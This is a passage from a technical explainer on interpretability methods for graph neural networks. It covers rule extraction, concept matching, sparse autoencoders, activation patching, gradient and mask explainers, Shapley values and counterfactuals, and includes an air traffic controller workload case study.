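The maximum is 0.25, for a description that picks out exactly the right nodes when they are half of the total.

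One artificial dataset, BA2, hides either a five-node ring or a "house" (a square with a triangle on top) in each graph. A rule with six channels fired in 474 graphs that the network classed as houses and only 16 that it classed as rings. The best description of this rule was a node that has two neighbours and is not in a triangle, but has one neighbour that is, which matches a bottom corner of the house. This description scored 0.24. For a network trained to recognise DNA-damaging molecules, the descriptions included a nitro group, part of an aromatic amine and a chain of six carbons that occurs in known toxic structures.

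A rule's description does not always explain why the rule is linked to a particular class. For example, one rule linked to the house class matched nodes with two neighbours and no triangles nearby, but such nodes are common in both kinds of graph.

The larger weakness, which Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues acknowledge, is that INSIDE-GNN chooses descriptions from the dataset without querying the network further. If every nitro group in the data is attached to an aromatic ring, "nitro group" and "nitro group on a ring" fit equally well. An engineer can distinguish between them by giving the network a molecule whose nitro group is not on a ring and checking whether the rule's channels activate.

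### How well the rules performed

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues tested INSIDE-GNN on six datasets, using networks with three layers of 20 channels. Given only the number of nodes that activated each rule, a simple decision tree reproduced between 86% and 98% of the networks' outputs on test graphs. The rules therefore captured most of the information behind the decisions, but each rule was still an unnamed group of channels.

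They also removed the parts of each graph that a rule marked and counted how often the predicted class changed. The table gives the results for Mutagenicity, which has 4,337 molecules and is the larger of the two commonly used DNA-damage datasets.

| Explanation | Share of graph removed | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| INSIDE-GNN, all nodes that activate a rule | 27% | 83% |
| INSIDE-GNN, ten edges | 2% | 60% |
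| GNNExplainer, ten edges | 2% | 40% |
| PGM-Explainer | 4% | 34% |
| PGExplainer, ten edges | 2% | 26% |

INSIDE-GNN still did best among the rows with ten edges, which are the fair comparison. But for each graph, the researchers used the rule that produced the largest change, so they chose the explanation with the same measure they used to judge it. The rival methods date from 2019 and 2020, so the result is weak evidence of how INSIDE-GNN compares with newer ones.

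On BA2, INSIDE-GNN also has a perfect score for preserving predictions when only the marked part remains, but the marked part was about 99% of the graph, which makes the score much less impressive. On the other five datasets, GNNExplainer preserved predictions better, although it kept about half of each graph.

Finding the rules took between three minutes and 59 hours per network. After that, explaining a graph took less than a tenth of a second. An airspace or grid operator could accept a long search before deployment, but would have to repeat it whenever the network was retrained.

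### Matching single channels to concepts

Xuanyuan and colleagues, whose network had channels for nitro groups and carbon rings, start instead by writing a list of base concepts that a person can check, such as "is a carbon", "is next to two oxygens" or "has three neighbours". A search then combines these concepts with "and", "or" and "not" to find the formula that best matches where a channel fires. At each stage, the search keeps the ten best formulas and tries to extend them.

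To score a formula on one graph, let $C$ be the set of nodes where the formula is true and $T$ the set where the channel exceeds a threshold. Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{|C \cap T|}{|C \cup T|} \times \frac{\text{activation at nodes in } C}{\text{total activation}}$$

The first factor measures how well the two sets overlap, and the second measures how much of the channel's signal the concept covers. The method averages the score over all the graphs and picks the threshold that gives the highest average.

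The second channel of the sector network, for example, is 1 at C and zero elsewhere. The concept "has a neighbour changing level" is true of B and C. Its overlap with the channel is 1/2 and it covers all the activation, so it scores 0.5. "Has at least two neighbours changing level" is true only of C and scores a perfect 1.

The perfect score is misleading, because the channel also subtracts the neighbours that are about to leave. If an aircraft had two neighbours changing level and both were about to leave, the formula would be true but the channel would be zero. A vocabulary without comparisons cannot express what the channel does, so the search returns the nearest formula it can build. The score is the only sign of a mismatch, and on a few graphs even a mismatched formula can score very well.

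The vocabulary for molecules has a similar gap. It includes atom types, neighbouring atoms and numbers of neighbours, but not ring membership. The search therefore could not produce a formula for "carbon ring", so the name must depend partly on people looking at pictures of the atoms where the channel fired. An engineer who wants to claim that the channel detects rings should add ring membership to the vocabulary and test whether the score rises.

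The matches were good overall. In a network that sorts Reddit threads, one channel responded where a few users answered many others, a strong sign of a question-and-answer thread. In the film network, many channels perfectly matched a simple limit on the number of links. For molecules and Reddit threads, though, the channels that mattered most to the predictions typically scored only about 0.5. Xuanyuan and colleagues consider such scores good enough for useful explanations. They may be good enough for a developer exploring a model, but they are a weak basis for telling a controller what a warning means.

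Training also affected how easily channels could be named. On the molecules, networks trained for 100 passes through the data were as accurate as those trained for 400, but their channels matched concepts much better. In ten-layer networks, the average score fell with depth. A developer who needs nameable channels could therefore stop training earlier or use fewer layers, and check whether accuracy suffers.

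### GraphTrail: one formula for the whole model

A list of named channels does not show how the network combines them. GraphTrail (Armgaan, Dalmia, Medya and Ranu, 2024) tries to replace the whole network with a logical formula, such as "mutagenic if the molecule contains pattern 1, or pattern 2 without pattern 3".

GraphTrail's patterns are computation trees, which show every route by which information reaches a node. They are a natural choice because two nodes with the same tree always have the same vector. GraphTrail estimates how much each tree contributes to the network's predictions using Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a tree to different combinations of the others, and keeps the trees that contribute most. It then searches for a short formula over these trees that reproduces the network's outputs. Finally, it shows a subgraph for each tree so that people can read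 the formula. Some later methods have a language model write the rule in words.

The main measure of success is rule fidelity, which Raj and Mileo define in *Neurosymbolic Methods for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* as the share of the network's predictions that the rules reproduce. This differs from Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, which involve deleting parts of one graph. Raj and Mileo also measure rule length, because a formula with hundreds of terms may be faithful but unreadable. They warn that rules for a whole model can miss rare but important routes to a decision, which are often the ones that matter in an accident.

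GraphTrail may be weakest at the last step, from tree to subgraph. In *LogicXGNN*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that its internal formula had a fidelity of 66% on Mutagenicity, but none of the subgraphs shown to the user was a chemically possible molecule fragment or occurred in the data. The 66% applies to the formula, not to what a chemist would read. Geng and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so an independent repeat would be useful. A fidelity of 66% is also modest, because always guessing the larger class, which contains about 55% of these molecules, would agree with an accurate network more than half the time.

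Like GraphTrail, XGNN can produce unrealistic patterns. It generates graphs that maximise the score for a class, and when Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues ran it, only one of its 40 graphs occurred in any molecule in the data.

LogicXGNN avoids the problem by building its rules from neighbourhoods that exist in the data. It uses a decision tree to find the few channels and thresholds that best separate the network's predicted classes. It then labels each node by the shape of its neighbourhood and by which of those channels exceed their thresholds. A second decision tree turns the labels into rules, and a third expresses the labels in terms of input features. In the paper's small example, the resulting rule is that a graph belongs to class 1 if it has a node with exactly two neighbours.

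Geng and colleagues then measure fidelity on the final rules, as a user would apply them. By that measure, LogicXGNN beat earlier methods by more than 20% on average. The translation still loses information because the thresholds come from averages over whole graphs, but the method applies them to single nodes. A node can exceed a threshold even when the graph's average does not.

Rules can also come from the inputs alone. *ARM-Explainer* (Sharman and Hassini, 2025) searches for node features that often accompany a GNN's predictions. But the median confidence of its best rules was 0.49, so when a typical rule's condition held, its conclusion held only about half the time.

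### SliceGX: finding the layer where an error begins

A developer who knows a prediction is wrong may care more about where it went wrong than about a formula for the model. *SliceGX* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cuts a trained network after a chosen layer and attaches the original final layer there. The cut network, or slice, gives the prediction the model would make if message passing stopped at that point.

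For each slice, SliceGX looks for a small connected subgraph that either produces the same prediction by itself or changes the prediction when removed. It must have the same effect on the full network. The method separates nodes that influence the result from connectors, which merely link them to the node in question. It prefers subgraphs with a high value of

$$f = \gamma I + (1 - \gamma) D$$

$I$ is the share of nodes that the chosen nodes noticeably influence, $D$ is the share whose vectors differ clearly from those of the chosen nodes, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between $I$ and $D$. Values of $\gamma$ between 0.6 and 0.8 worked best. The diversity term $D$ keeps the method from choosing several near-identical nodes.

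In one case, a three-layer network labelled a fraudulent review as benign. The slices after the first and second layers labelled it correctly, so the error arose in the third. Comparing the subgraphs pointed to a benign review three steps away. A developer could retrain the third layer or try a network with two layers. An air traffic developer could use the same approach to check whether a false warning began with an aircraft's immediate neighbours or with traffic farther off.

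On Cora, the citation dataset, SliceGX had a Fidelity+ of 0.71 and a Fidelity− of 0.05. The next best scores were 0.64 for Fidelity+, from FlowX, and 0.10 for Fidelity−, from SubgraphX. SliceGX did worse on a large Amazon dataset, scoring 0.17 and 0.45. These figures are for the final layer, so they do not test the slicing. In a separate comparison across layers, SliceGX did better than FlowX and GraphMask, the two competing methods that could explain earlier layers.

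A slice can mislead because training fitted the final layer only to the vectors of the last round. In the sector network, the pooled first number is 5 after one round and 16 after two. A final layer fitted to two rounds could label the sector quiet because of the 5, even though nothing had gone wrong in the first round. A developer should therefore measure a slice's accuracy on many nodes before interpreting it. If the slice is hardly better than guessing, its label for one node is not evidence of where an error began.

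### Sparse autoencoders on GNNs

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each node's vector as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Ideally, each direction stands for one feature, even if the original channels mix several. Researchers developed the technique mostly for language models and applied it to GNNs in 2025 and 2026.

The most detailed case is GraphCast. MacMillan and Ouellette expressed each node's 512-channel vector using at most 32 of 4,096 directions, which they learned from 2.39 billion node vectors covering 40 years of weather data. Besides the cyclone feature, they found two features that follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no ice data. They point out that this is only a correlation.

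They also repeated the procedure on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its features also had daily and seasonal cycles, because the weather does, so a feature that rises every afternoon is poor evidence of anything the network learned. But the trained network's features corresponded more closely to weather patterns, while the random network's mostly marked fixed regions.

To test the cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette changed its strength and left everything else in the vector alone. If $v$ is a node's vector, $w$ the feature's direction and $\alpha$ its strength at that node, the new vector is

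$$\tilde{v} = v + \gamma \alpha w$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$ the feature is 10% stronger, and with $\gamma = -0.1$ it is 10% weaker. The researchers applied the change at each of 40 forecast steps, covering ten days of Hurricane Ida. Higher values gave stronger winds and lower central pressure, and moderate changes kept wind and pressure in the balance that physics requires, but at $\gamma = 0.5$ the storm grew out of control. This is good evidence that GraphCast uses the feature, within a limited range, but it doesn't show that the feature contains everything GraphCast represents about cyclones.

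*Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (Hu, Glatt and Liu, 2026) studies MeshGraphNet, a GNN that simulates fluids. Such models can predict the right swirls behind a cylinder but slightly too early or too late. The researchers found pairs of features that rise and fall a quarter of a cycle apart, like a sine and a cosine, and rotated each pair to move the pattern forwards or backwards in time. This reduced the error by 26.1%, compared with 16.0% with principal components (the directions in which the vectors vary most) and 4.1% with the raw channels.

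Scaling the features or fixing them at a set value didn't help, and sometimes made the results much worse. An engineer who had tried only those changes might have wrongly concluded that the features had nothing to do with timing. The target was a time-shifted copy of the model's own prediction, so the experiment shows control over the simulation, not better agreement with real sensors.

For molecules, A S and colleagues trained an autoencoder on SynFlowNet and compared its 128 factors with chemical properties such as polarity. This comparison can suggest names for the factors but cannot show that the network used them.

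### Activation patching

Activation patching measures how much a chosen part of a network contributes to an output. The engineer replaces that part's activations with reference values and lets the rest of the computation continue. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the effect as

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]}))$$

Here $S$ is the chosen part, $\tilde{h}_S$ holds the reference values and $M$ turns the output into a single number. The reference values usually come from a second run on a changed input, though some researchers use zeros or averages.

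In the sector network, suppose the second run has A flying level. The score before the logistic function falls from 2.19 to 0.07, a drop of 2.12. To find out how A's change of level reaches the output, an engineer can rerun the original input, replacing one channel at a time with its values from the second run. Replacing the first channel lowers the score by 1.38, and replacing the second lowers it by 0.74. About two thirds of the effect passes through the count of aircraft changing level, and one third through the comparison with aircraft about to leave. In a deeper network, the two drops may not add up to the total, because later layers can combine the channels.

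So far, few published studies intervene on the inner parts of GNNs. *MINAR*, which estimates the effect of removing individual connections, studies networks trained to carry out algorithms. The interventions on GraphCast and MeshGraphNet concern physics. None of this work tests the warnings of an operational safety system.

### Settings, warning signs and checks

Every method requires choices that can change the explanation without any change in the network.

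| Method | Main choices | Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSIDE-GNN | Layer; "on" means above zero; properties or subgraphs for descriptions | Many rules share one description | Build graphs that fit the description and see whether the rule fires |
| Neuron-concept matching | Layer; threshold for each channel; base concepts | Important channels score about 0.5 | Add concepts and score again on unseen graphs |
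| GraphTrail | Number of trees; length of formula | Subgraphs that cannot exist; fidelity close to guessing | Apply the rules as printed to unseen graphs |
| SliceGX | Layers; size limit; thresholds for influence and difference | The "explanation" is the whole neighbourhood | Measure each slice's accuracy, then remove the subgraph |
| Sparse autoencoder | Layer; number of directions; how many can be active; labels for naming them | Similar features appear in a random network | Retrain the autoencoder, then strengthen and weaken the feature in small steps |

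SliceGX returns the whole neighbourhood when it finds no smaller subgraph that qualifies. For sparse autoencoders, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends monitoring how many features are active and checking how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations left out of its training data.

Testing on unseen graphs can reveal descriptions that fit by accident. The engineer settles on a description, predicts where the channel or rule will fire on new graphs, and only then looks at the activations. For air traffic, the new graphs should include both ordinary and unusual situations. If aircraft about to leave were rare in the test data, the formula "at least two neighbours changing level" would pass many tests before its error showed.

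Stability across training seeds (the random starting points of training) can be tested in two ways. The engineer can retrain the GNN and compare descriptions rather than channel numbers, since channel 6 may well do something else in the new network. A description that appears in only one of five networks may still be true of that network, which could be enough if it is the one in use. The engineer can also keep the same GNN and retrain only the explanation method. A different explanation is more worrying in this case, because nothing about the GNN's decision has changed.

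*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports such instability outside the GNN literature. It compared maps of how features influence one another, taken from autoencoders trained with different seeds. Matching features one to one reproduced a map with a score of only 0.22, where 1 is perfect. Allowing each feature to match a combination of features raised the score to 0.57. Two autoencoders may thus contain much of the same information but divide it into different features, which people will then name differently.

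Deleting a concept tests whether the network uses it, but deleting one channel is often not enough. Xuanyuan and colleagues found at least three channels in one network that all detected nitro groups. If an engineer deletes only one, the others can keep the prediction unchanged, and the engineer might conclude that nitro groups don't matter. The remedy is to delete all the matching channels at once and compare the effect with that of deleting the same number of randomly chosen channels.

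A deletion can also put the network into a state that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this risk. In the sector network, aircraft C has the vector (2, 1), and setting its first channel to zero gives (0, 1). Real traffic cannot produce this vector, because the second channel is positive only if a neighbour is changing level, and the first is then at least 1. Copying values from a run in which A stays level would instead give C the vector (1, 0), which does occur in real traffic.

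## Explaining one decision by parts of the input graph

An engineer can also explain a decision by finding which nodes, edges and features of the input the output depended on, without naming anything inside the network. The explanation then uses terms operators already know, such as aircraft, power lines or atoms. But "depended on" can mean several things, and each method measures a different one. Even in the four-aircraft sector network, the methods give different answers about which aircraft matter.

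### Gradients

The gradient of a score with respect to an input feature is the rate at which the score changes when the feature changes slightly. The simplest gradient method, saliency, takes its size as the feature's importance:

$$s_i = \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

Here $f$ is the network's score and $x_i$ is one feature of one node. Sensitivity Analysis, an early method for GNNs described in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023), squares the gradients instead.

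In the sector network, the gradient for "changing level" is 2.12 for both aircraft A and aircraft B. B is flying level, but a change of level there would raise the score just as much. Saliency therefore shows what the score is sensitive to. That might help a controller decide which aircraft to leave alone, but it explains poorly why the warning appeared.

Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value solves this problem. A still gets 2.12, but B and C get 0. D gets 0.92, which is 1.66 for changing level plus −0.74 for being about to leave. The four figures add up to 3.04, which is the score of 2.19 without the final layer's constant of −0.85. Most networks also have constants in their inner layers, so their figures may not add up in this way.

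Gradients can also understate a cause when the network is already confident. At a probability of 0.90 the logistic curve is flattening out, so the gradient predicts that levelling A would lower the probability by 0.19. The real drop is 0.38. Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a neutral input $x'$, called the baseline, to the real input $x$:

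$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

The baseline is often all zeros, according to *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022). In the sector network, this is a sensible neutral baseline because zeros mean that every aircraft is flying level and staying. If altitude were a feature, zeros would put every aircraft at sea level, so the engineer would have to choose and justify another baseline.

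Grad-CAM, a method from image recognition, combines gradients with activations. *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* (2020) adapts it to graphs. It gives each channel $k$ a weight $w_k$ based on the gradient of the score with respect to that channel, and scores node $v$ as

$$L(v) = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k w_k h_{v,k}\right)$$

The sector network's weights are 0.46 and 0.74, so Grad-CAM gives C a score of 1.66 and the other three aircraft 0.46 each. Like a map of the raw activations, it highlights C, where message passing gathered the evidence, rather than A and D, where that evidence came from.

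Gradients work for edges too. He and Mishne (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, give every edge a weight of 1 and take the gradient with respect to that weight. They compare this with deleting the edge and running the network again. In the sector network, the two methods agree on three of the four edges:

| Edge | Gradient | Drop in score when deleted |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.46 | 0.46 |
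| A–C | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| B–C | 0 | −0.74 |
| C–D | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Deleting the edge B–C raises the score because C's imminent departure no longer cancels out A's change of level at B. The gradient doesn't show this effect because B's second channel is exactly at the point where ReLU switches on, and software normally takes the slope there to be zero.

A gradient explanation of a whole-graph prediction needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Explaining a separate prediction for every node takes longer. Llorente, Boal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* that a grid engineer cannot explain all the substations in one pass, because if two substations share a neighbour, the backward pass adds their gradients together there and nobody can tell which part belongs to which prediction. They divide the graph into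 clusters, copy the missing neighbours at the borders, and explain one node from each cluster at a time. This gives the same results but takes extra memory to store the copies.

### GNNExplainer: learning a mask

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, considered gradients unsuitable for graphs, partly because an edge either exists or does not, so a tiny change to it has no real meaning. Their method looks instead for a small subgraph that is enough to produce the prediction. It maximises the mutual information $I$ between the prediction $Y$ and the subgraph $S$, including the features of its nodes:

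$$\max_{S} \; I(Y; S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $H(Y)$ is fixed because the network is already trained, so the method in effect looks for the subgraph that leaves the least uncertainty in the network's prediction. Ying and colleagues also cap the subgraph's size.

Testing every subgraph is impossible, because a graph with only 40 edges has about a trillion subsets of edges. GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge a number $\omega$ between 0 and 1, where 0 drops the edge and 1 keeps it. This relaxation turns the search into a problem that gradient descent can handle. He and Mishne give the loss that most implementations minimise:

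$$-\log P(y \mid G_\Omega) + \alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \omega_{ij} + \beta H(\Omega)$$

The first term is small when the masked graph $G_\Omega$ still produces the original prediction $y$. The second penalizes size, and the third pushes each number in the mask towards 0 or 1. Keeping only the edges with numbers above a threshold, or a fixed number of the highest-scoring edges, then turns the mask into a subgraph. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical argument for the relaxation assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, but they report that the relaxation often works well.

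The method can learn a similar mask for features. Setting a feature to zero may not remove it, because zero can carry information. In the sector network, for example, zero means "flying level". Ying and colleagues therefore replace masked features with values drawn from the data.

The size penalty can determine the explanation. The table shows which edges of the sector graph minimise the loss if each edge must be fully kept or fully dropped.

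| Penalty per edge (α) | Edges kept | Probability of overload with those edges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | A–B, A–C, C–D | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | A–B, A–C | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | A–B or A–C, equally good | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.52 |

The first two explanations make the network more confident than the original graph did, at 0.90, because they leave out B–C, the edge that counted against the warning. He and Mishne prove for simple networks that GNNExplainer follows the sign of the edge gradients, keeping edges that support the prediction and dropping the rest. Its explanations therefore don't show whether a dropped edge counted against the prediction or was irrelevant.

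One demonstration used a network that predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. When it predicted red, GNNExplainer gave a score of zero both to edges to blue neighbours, which were evidence against the prediction, and to edges to irrelevant grey ones. An engineer can recover the contrary evidence by running the method again with the opposite class as the target, which would be worth doing for any warning that a controller might need to dismiss.

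GNNExplainer has to learn a new mask for every prediction, which *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* considers prohibitive for the largest drug databases. Each explanation takes 100 to 150 optimisation steps at the default settings. *Knowledge Graphs for drug repurposing* points out that repeated runs can also give different explanations of the same case unless the engineer fixes the random seed. Later methods avoid training anew for each prediction. PGExplainer, for example, trains one explainer in advance and then produces each explanation in a single pass.

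### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among the players of a cooperative game. For a GNN, the players can be nodes and the payout is the score. If $\nu(T)$ is the score when only the nodes in $T$ keep their real features, the Shapley value of node $i$ among $n$ nodes is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{n \binom{n-1}{|T|}} \left[ \nu(T \cup \{i\}) - \nu(T) \right]$$

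The bracket is the change in the score when node $i$ joins the group $T$, and the formula averages this change over all the orders in which the nodes could join. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, list the properties that make the division attractive. The values add up to the difference between the real score and the score with every node masked. A node that never changes the score gets zero, and two nodes with interchangeable effects get equal values.

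Suppose that masking an aircraft in the sector network sets both its features to 0. C has no effect if it joins before A, but if it joins after A, it lowers the score by 0.74, because its departure cancels out A's change of level at B. C's average is therefore −0.37. A contributes 2.86 without C and 2.12 with C, so its average is 2.49. D always contributes 0.92.

| Aircraft | Saliency for "changing level" | Gradient × input | Grad-CAM | Drop when aircraft deleted | Shapley value |
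|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.12 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 2.12 | 2.49 |
| B | 2.12 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0 |
| C | 1.84 | 0 | 1.66 | 0.92 | −0.37 |
| D | 1.66 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Every column is a correct calculation on the same network. Deleting C lowers the score by 0.92 because C passes on information from A and D, but C's own features count slightly against the warning. A screen that labels C only as "important" would hide this difference.

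Shapley interactions extend Shapley values to groups of nodes. For two nodes, the interaction is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. For A and C, this is 2.12 − 2.86 − 0 = −0.74. The interaction is positive when the nodes add more together than separately, and negative when they overlap or counteract each other.

The exact calculation requires running the network once for every subset of nodes. For a molecule with 30 atoms, that is 2³⁰ runs, about a billion. Muschalik and colleagues reduced this to 7,693 runs with a method called GraphSHAP-IQ. It skips any group of nodes that does not fit within a single node's K-hop neighbourhood, because these nodes cannot all interact during message passing. This shortcut is exact only if the pooling and the output layer are linear. With a nonlinear output layer, distant nodes can interact after pooling, and Muschalik and colleagues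 found that they did.

Interactions between nodes can show that a motif matters as a whole. In one molecule that a graph neural network correctly classed as DNA-damaging, the bonds within the nitro groups contributed most, rather than the nitrogen atoms alone. For another graph neural network, trained to recognise benzene rings, the largest positive interaction in one molecule involved all six carbon atoms of the ring. In a simulated water network, by contrast, the predicted spread of chlorine depended mostly on single nodes, and the interactions between pairs of nodes followed the flow of the water.

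### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to the graph that alters the decision:

$$\min_{G'} \; d(G, G') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{y}(G') \neq \hat{y}(G)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class and $d$ measures the size of the change, for example as the number of deleted edges. *CF-GNNExplainer* searches only over edge deletions. In the sector network, it would find no change that alters the prediction. Even with all four edges deleted, the probability of overload is 0.52, because A and D still count as changing level. A search that can change features finds that levelling both A and D is enough to alter the prediction.

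The engineer therefore has to decide which changes to allow. A controller can stop a climb but cannot make two nearby aircraft stop being near each other. Without such limits, the smallest change that flips the decision may also only expose a weakness of the network, such as sensitivity to a slight difference in reported speed. A developer would want to know about that, but it would not help a controller decide what to do.

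The number of possible changes grows quickly with the number of aircraft changed at once. Among 40 aircraft, there are 780 pairs to level and 9,880 groups of three. A search can learn a mask instead of testing every combination, using a loss that rewards a different decision and penalises each change. However, it may miss a smaller change that would also alter the decision.

### Choosing a method

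| Method | Question it answers | Cost for one whole-graph decision | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | What is the score sensitive to? | One forward and one backward pass | Quick checks during development |
| Integrated gradients | How much did each feature add, compared with a baseline? | Usually tens of passes | Features with a natural neutral value |
| GNNExplainer | Which small subgraph is enough for this prediction? | 100 or more optimisation steps | Offline searches for motifs, such as chemical groups |
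| Single deletions | What if this node were absent? | One run per node, plus the original | Nodes that could really be absent, such as aircraft |
| Shapley values | What is each node's share, allowing for the others? | Up to 2ⁿ runs for n nodes | Small graphs, or investigations with time to spare |
| Counterfactual search | What would have changed the decision? | Depends on the allowed changes | Affected people, and operators who can act on the answer |

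Simple methods are a reasonable place to start. He and Mishne note that saliency often outperforms more sophisticated methods in published comparisons. Bahi writes that in science an explanation can serve as a hypothesis for an expert to test. A chemist can therefore tolerate a few wrong suggestions, unlike a controller who has to act on a warning.

### A real case: air traffic over London

Edward Henderson, Dewi Gould and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter used single deletions in *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks*. Their network estimates how much work a traffic situation will create for a controller. They describe it as a research tool that is "not intended for operational deployment" but could help with controller training and airspace redesign.

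The data come from the London Middle Sector, where most aircraft are climbing or descending between busy airports and cruising altitude. The researchers used radar tracks and 116,614 controllers' instructions, known as clearances, from 46,570 flights between July and September 2019. They took a snapshot every three minutes between 05:30 and 18:30, which produced about 21,000 scenarios.

The final test set covered one week in August. The paper gives its size as 1,550 scenarios in one place and 2,279 in another. Only the lower figure fits a one-week period, which could contain at most about 1,820 such snapshots.

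Each aircraft in or near the sector is a node. Its features include position, altitude, speed, rate of climb, the height still to gain or lose before leaving the sector, and whether the crew is in contact with the sector's controllers. An aircraft's vertical range covers its current altitude, the altitude it is cleared to and the altitude at which it must leave the sector. Two aircraft share an edge if their vertical ranges overlap, with a buffer of 1,000 feet. The edge's features are the distance between the two aircraft and their closing speed.

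After two rounds of message passing with attention, the model predicts the number of clearances each aircraft will receive in the next ten minutes and the total for the scenario. These counts include only heading, altitude or speed instructions to aircraft already present.

The number of clearances an aircraft receives is a poor measure of the work it causes. An aircraft flying straight through may need no instructions but force the controller to turn three others. The researchers therefore delete each aircraft $v_i$ in turn and record how far the predicted total falls:

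$$\phi_i = C(G) - C(G \setminus \{v_i\})$$

$C(G)$ is the predicted total for the whole graph. If the total is 12 with an aircraft and 9 without it, that aircraft's score is 3.

The researchers compared the network's predictions with those of a simple rule and two standard methods based on decision trees. The rule counts one clearance for each aircraft that still needs one to reach its exit altitude. The tree methods used each aircraft's own features but not its neighbours'.

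| Method | Average error, in clearances | Median error when controllers issued 12 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GNN | 1.83 | −2.0 |
| XGBoost | 1.86 | −3.6 |
| Random forest | 1.87 | −3.9 |
| Simple rule | 3.44 | Not reported |

The GNN's average advantage over the tree methods is tiny. It did clearly better in the busiest scenarios, but the researchers attribute this to training it on more such scenarios, so the graph may not be responsible. Connecting the aircraft at random increased the GNN's error more than scrambling any single feature did, so the trained network relies on its edges, though a model trained without them might do nearly as well.

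To check the deletion scores, the researchers compared them with existing measures of complexity over four hours of traffic and examined three moments closely:

- At about 10:40, only four aircraft were in contact with the controller, and nearly all the scores were low. The exception was an aircraft that had to cross the whole sector. The controller issued five clearances in the next ten minutes.
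- Just after 12:00, seven aircraft were in contact and two more were about to enter. The highest scores went to new arrivals and to aircraft heading for the middle of the sector at overlapping altitudes. The controller issued 26 clearances.
- At about 12:25, the tool that UK control centres already use rated the complexity as average, but the GNN's scores peaked. Northbound and westbound aircraft had to cross while changing altitude, and the controller issued 18 clearances.

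The sum of the scores correlated at 0.91 with the number of clearances issued and at 0.74 with the number of aircraft. The existing tool's correlations were 0.76 and 0.94, so it followed traffic more closely than the amount of work. But the researchers had trained the GNN to predict clearances, which gives it an advantage in this comparison.

This validation is qualitative. No controllers marked which aircraft they found demanding, and the researchers propose collecting such labels next. The deletion scores are true of the model in a narrow sense, because each is computed from the model's actual prediction without that aircraft. It is still unknown whether they also match the demands a controller experiences.

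### Interacting nodes

Deleting one part of the graph at a time can miss causes that overlap. Suppose two aircraft both block a third from climbing, and either one alone would force the controller to turn the third. Deleting one blocker leaves the other, so the predicted total does not change and both score zero. Deleting both would reveal their effect.

The opposite error occurs when two parts matter only together. Ying and colleagues give the example of an edge that matters only because another path completes a cycle with it. Deleting either part removes the whole effect, so each gets full credit for it. In the sector network, the four deletion scores add up to 4.42, although the aircraft together account for only 3.04.

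Exact Shapley values would divide the total properly, and they would be practical to compute for a sector, because twelve aircraft need 4,096 runs of a small network, one for each subset of the aircraft.

### Thresholds chosen by hand

A mask gives every edge a number, so someone has to decide how many edges to show. Ying and colleagues set the limit at 10 edges for real data. For artificial graphs, they set it to the size of the planted pattern, which an engineer with real data could not know. *CGMega*, which uses GNNExplainer to find groups of genes involved in cancer, allows at most 20 edges within two steps of a gene and also applies a threshold to the mask.

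Limiting an explanation to a set number of edges makes it readable, but can leave out a real cause or add a meaningless edge to reach that number. An engineer should choose the number before looking at the results, and check whether a slightly different number would change what the user concludes.

### Impossible graphs

Deleting part of a graph can leave one that could not exist. For example, removing the nitrogen atom from a nitro group leaves two oxygen atoms without any bonds. A mask that gives a chemical bond a weight of 0.4 also describes a molecule that could not exist. The network still returns a number for these inputs, but its training gives no reason to trust that number. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) tries to reduce the problem by sampling many subgraphs through small random edits.

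Muschalik and colleagues keep every node and edge but replace the masked nodes' features with the average over the graph. For molecules, this creates an "average atom" that does not exist, so it is often better to swap one real chemical group for another.

Deleting a node causes fewer problems in air traffic graphs, because a sector with one fewer aircraft is still an ordinary sector. But the remaining data can show the deleted aircraft's effects. If a controller stopped one aircraft's climb because another was in the way, deleting the second leaves the first waiting at its altitude for no visible reason.

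### Several equally good subgraphs

A message-passing network cannot distinguish between two interchangeable nitro groups in a molecule. Xu, Tao and Tan (2026), in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, studied 25 molecules with such groups. Integrated gradients gave the two groups exactly equal importance in every molecule. But when the researchers reported only the ten most important edges, as is common, six of the 25 explanations showed just one of the groups. In all six, the other group explained the network's decision equally well.

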